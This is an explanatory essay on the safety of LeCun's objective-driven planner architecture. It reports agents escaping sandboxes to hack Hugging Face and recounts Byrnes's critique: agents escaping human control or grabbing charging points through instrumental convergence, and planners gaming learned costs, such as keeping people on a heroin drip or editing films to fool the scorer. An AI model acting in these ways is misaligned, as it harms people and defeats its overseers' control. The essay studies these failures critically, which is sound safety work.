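LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, a Paris company where he is executive chairman. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest seed round in European history. Its planned applications include robotics, health care and industrial process control. In a simulation of industrial process control, Boney and colleagues' planner found valve settings that its model predicted would work well but that sent the reactor over its pressure limit.

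Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, which Fortune published on 1 October 2026. Forlini asked him about recent incidents involving AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and called them "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain the agents, and said "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

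LeCun's account may be right, but it doesn't support guardrails. A planner that exploits its cost function is also doing exactly what it was asked to do. A sandbox is a safety rule written by engineers, and according to him several leading labs wrote it badly. He can reply that better engineers would write better rules. That is plausible, but it makes the safety of his design depend on their skill as much as on the architecture.

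In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that fine-tuning alone can't fully constrain language models, whereas objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. He conceded that building such systems would not be simple but considered it an engineering problem. A Korean article on the event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), quotes him as saying that AI progresses gradually across many fields, so a system that suddenly dominates humanity is impossible. If progress is gradual, engineers have more time to correct guardrails, provided that early failures are visible and survivable.

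### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, wrote the most detailed reply to the 2022 paper. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes starts with the drives that LeCun lists, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. If a low battery adds to an agent's cost, and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that secure its power supply score better. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives to escape human control. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Byrnes calls this general pattern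 instrumental convergence.

The agent would therefore need other terms that make it care about people. LeCun suggests a lower cost when the agent perceives joy in people nearby, receives their praise or has their company, and a higher one when they are in pain. Byrnes tries to turn this into something an engineer could build:

1. Record video from the robot.
2. Have people rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether they are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain.
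3. Combine the ratings, with a negative weight on pain.
4. Train a network to predict the combined score from any frame.
5. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and in their delirium they thank it constantly. They are joyful, present, grateful and free of pain, so the scene gets the best possible rating on all five questions. No choice of weights with the intended signs would make an ordinary, healthy household score higher. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, though he doesn't claim that the robot would choose this particular plan.

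A network can also be wrong about a scene. The robot might find that films of happy people lower its cost even when no people are in the room, then edit a film until odd textures in the picture produce an extremely high score. The search has then found an input that the frozen network gets wrong, like the mosaic that a classifier labelled "tabby cat".

The critic adds a second source of error. It learns from the costs of situations the agent has already experienced or imagined, but a capable planner may consider actions that lead to situations unlike any of these. If the critic wrongly predicts a low future cost for such an action, the planner will favour it. Even a perfect intrinsic cost wouldn't prevent this, because the planner relies on the critic to estimate that cost beyond the end of its simulation.

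Byrnes considers adding a penalty that keeps the agent close to familiar situations. He thinks that the idea may have merit, but that the obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious planner had a milder form of this problem, because it avoided unfamiliar terrain whether the terrain was lava or gold.

He also objects that if researchers solve everything else before the intrinsic cost, they will know how to build powerful agents before they know how to make them care about people. He considers human kindness only weak evidence that a solution exists, since kindness might depend on growing up in a human body and community.

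### Costs that read the world model

One commenter correctly replied that the intrinsic cost would not take raw video as input. In LeCun's paper, the cost is computed from the state that the perception module estimates or the world model predicts. These states consist of latent variables, which are numbers with which a network has learned to represent what is going on.

Computing the cost from the world model's variables could help with the edited film, because a good world model should represent a screen showing happy people differently from happy people in the room. It does little about the heroin drip, because those people really are present and praising the robot.

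Byrnes accepts that the first error might become less serious, but he points out two new difficulties. People can rate a video frame, but they can't easily rate a list of numbers whose meaning they don't know. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the numbers represent. The meanings of the numbers also keep changing as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed. Suppose the seventh number stands for "a person is smiling" when the engineers freeze the cost. If further training changes its meaning to "a person is showing their teeth", the cost will also reward grimaces.

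Another commenter proposed training a network on video and text, then using it to judge how a typical person would feel. Byrnes replied that this kind of pretraining is already standard practice and doesn't solve the hard part. A pretrained network can still give wrong scores to the plans that a search selects.

### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, argues that changes could make the architecture safe. He treats "immutable" as an extreme case of "learns very slowly". In his view, the world model could also learn slowly, at least in its more abstract layers, so that the costs, the critic and people's understanding of the system could keep up. He suggests changing these layers only between versions, and perhaps not much within any five-year period.

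He would add separate networks that translate the world model's states into text, and a module he calls an altruism controller. In a later article, he proposed training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model.

Slower learning addresses the mismatch between a fixed cost and changing variables, but it gives up much of the quick learning from observation that LeCun wants the world model for. The translated states would make plans easier to check, but the translators are also learned, so a search that can exploit a scorer might also find states that the translators describe wrongly. An agent that learns its values from a language model's outputs inherits any flaws in those outputs, which is awkward for a design meant to replace language models on safety grounds.

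Participants in the forum discussion of the architecture also disagree about how readable its plans would be. The original post concedes a big advantage to the architecture's defenders, because a planner's choice can be clearly explained by its prediction that the action would lead to a certain low-cost state. One commenter replies that the prediction is still a set of vectors that people may not understand. The explanation is easier to find in such a planner than in a single trained policy, but a program can only reject catastrophic states that it can recognise.

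### Does a lower bound of zero help?

LeCun has also argued that minimising a cost is inherently less dangerous than maximising a reward. The forum post *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs* quotes his remark on social media that "Cost functions have a lower bound at zero". In his view, minimising them therefore can't lead to runaway behaviour unless the designers are very foolish.

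The remark has some merit. A machine with an unlimited reward can always gain by doing more, whereas one that has reached a cost of zero has nothing left to gain. But any reward with a maximum can be rewritten as a cost with a minimum of zero:

cost = highest possible reward − reward

This doesn't change how the plans rank, so the planner makes the same choice. In Byrnes's example, the people on the heroin drip would have a cost of zero.

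Nor does the bound limit the harm. Write the true cost as

true cost = stated cost + harm that the formula leaves out

If the stated cost can't fall below zero, the true cost is at least as large as the omitted harm, but designers need an upper limit on the true cost. In the logarithmic version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, x can't exceed 10, so maximising x is the same as minimising 10 − x, which never falls below zero. The loss still grows without limit as the minimum allowed value of y approaches zero.

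A planner may also never reach zero cost, because it can't be certain of success. Suppose a delivery robot's cost is 1,000 if it fails, and it estimates a failure chance of one in 1,000. Its expected cost is 1. If each extra precaution, such as taking over another charging point, cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten, the next three reduce the expected cost by 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. The robot therefore always has a reason to take another charging point unless the cost function penalises doing so. A penalty of 0.05 per point would make it stop after two. So the bound can help contain such behaviour, but only if the designers have thought to penalise taking the resource.

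LeCun's 2022 architecture doesn't even guarantee a lower bound of zero, since it describes pleasure as low or negative energy. Engineers could add a constant to raise the minimum to zero, if there is one, but that wouldn't change any of the planner's choices either.

### If the guardrails were hard limits

If guardrails are weighted terms in the cost function, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them. Designers could instead make the planner reject any plan that it predicts will break a guardrail. They would then not need to choose a weight, and the configurator could no longer trade safety for speed if it had no control over the guardrails. Designers would still have to make Mode 1 obey the guardrails.

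A ban on bumper contacts would stop the household robot from hitting the chair, but the robot could still topple it by dragging the rug. Banning toppled chairs would work better, but only if the robot represents the chair and predicts that it will fall.

LeCun's preferred type of world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes this less certain. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), its encoder may drop information that is hard to predict, and the configurator determines what perception treats as relevant to the task. Dropping such information is sensible for leaves beside a road. But the way a rug bunches up is also hard to predict and may seem irrelevant to crossing a room, and a guardrail can't detect the bunching if the encoder has discarded it.

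Hard limits also need a rule for handling uncertain outcomes. Suppose a plan has a 1% risk of hitting someone, and the planner rejects it only if a collision appears in one of 20 sampled futures. The plan passes 82% of the time. A stricter test would sample more futures or limit the estimated probability of a collision, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are.

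LeCun's formula for chatbots also applies to such a planner. If one in a million executed plans causes an irreversible harm that the guardrails fail to prevent, a robot that replans ten times a second has a 42% chance of running for 24 hours without causing one. As with tokens, this assumes that failures are independent, which may be too pessimistic for a robot doing the same safe job all day.

Sometimes no plan meets every limit, for example when a person steps in front of a moving robot. The planner then needs either a rule for choosing the least bad violation, which again requires weighting the penalties, or a safe default action. Stopping is a good default for a robot in a living room but a poor one for an aircraft.

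### What exists so far

Researchers have built several components of LeCun's proposal, including the world models and search in DINO-WM and related planners. Tian and colleagues found weaknesses in the planning and prediction that guardrails would rely on. Their tests did not cover guardrails, because DINO-WM's cost is only the distance to a goal image.

The best evidence for run-time guardrails comes from a language-model agent rather than the kind of planner LeCun proposes. Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty reduced the agent's violations in a text game. This supports LeCun's claim that checks at run time can add to what training achieves, and it suggests that developers can get that benefit without replacing language models.

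The complete agent is still a proposal. In 2022, Meta AI said the details still to be defined included exactly how to train the critic, build the configurator and use the memory. LeCun has since explained publicly why guardrails should constrain a planner, but his explanations don't include a formula for a guardrail that protects people. A useful first test would be to give a JEPA planner a few explicit guardrails, increase the amount of search until it finds plans that satisfy them all, and have people who didn't write the guardrails judge what those plans do.
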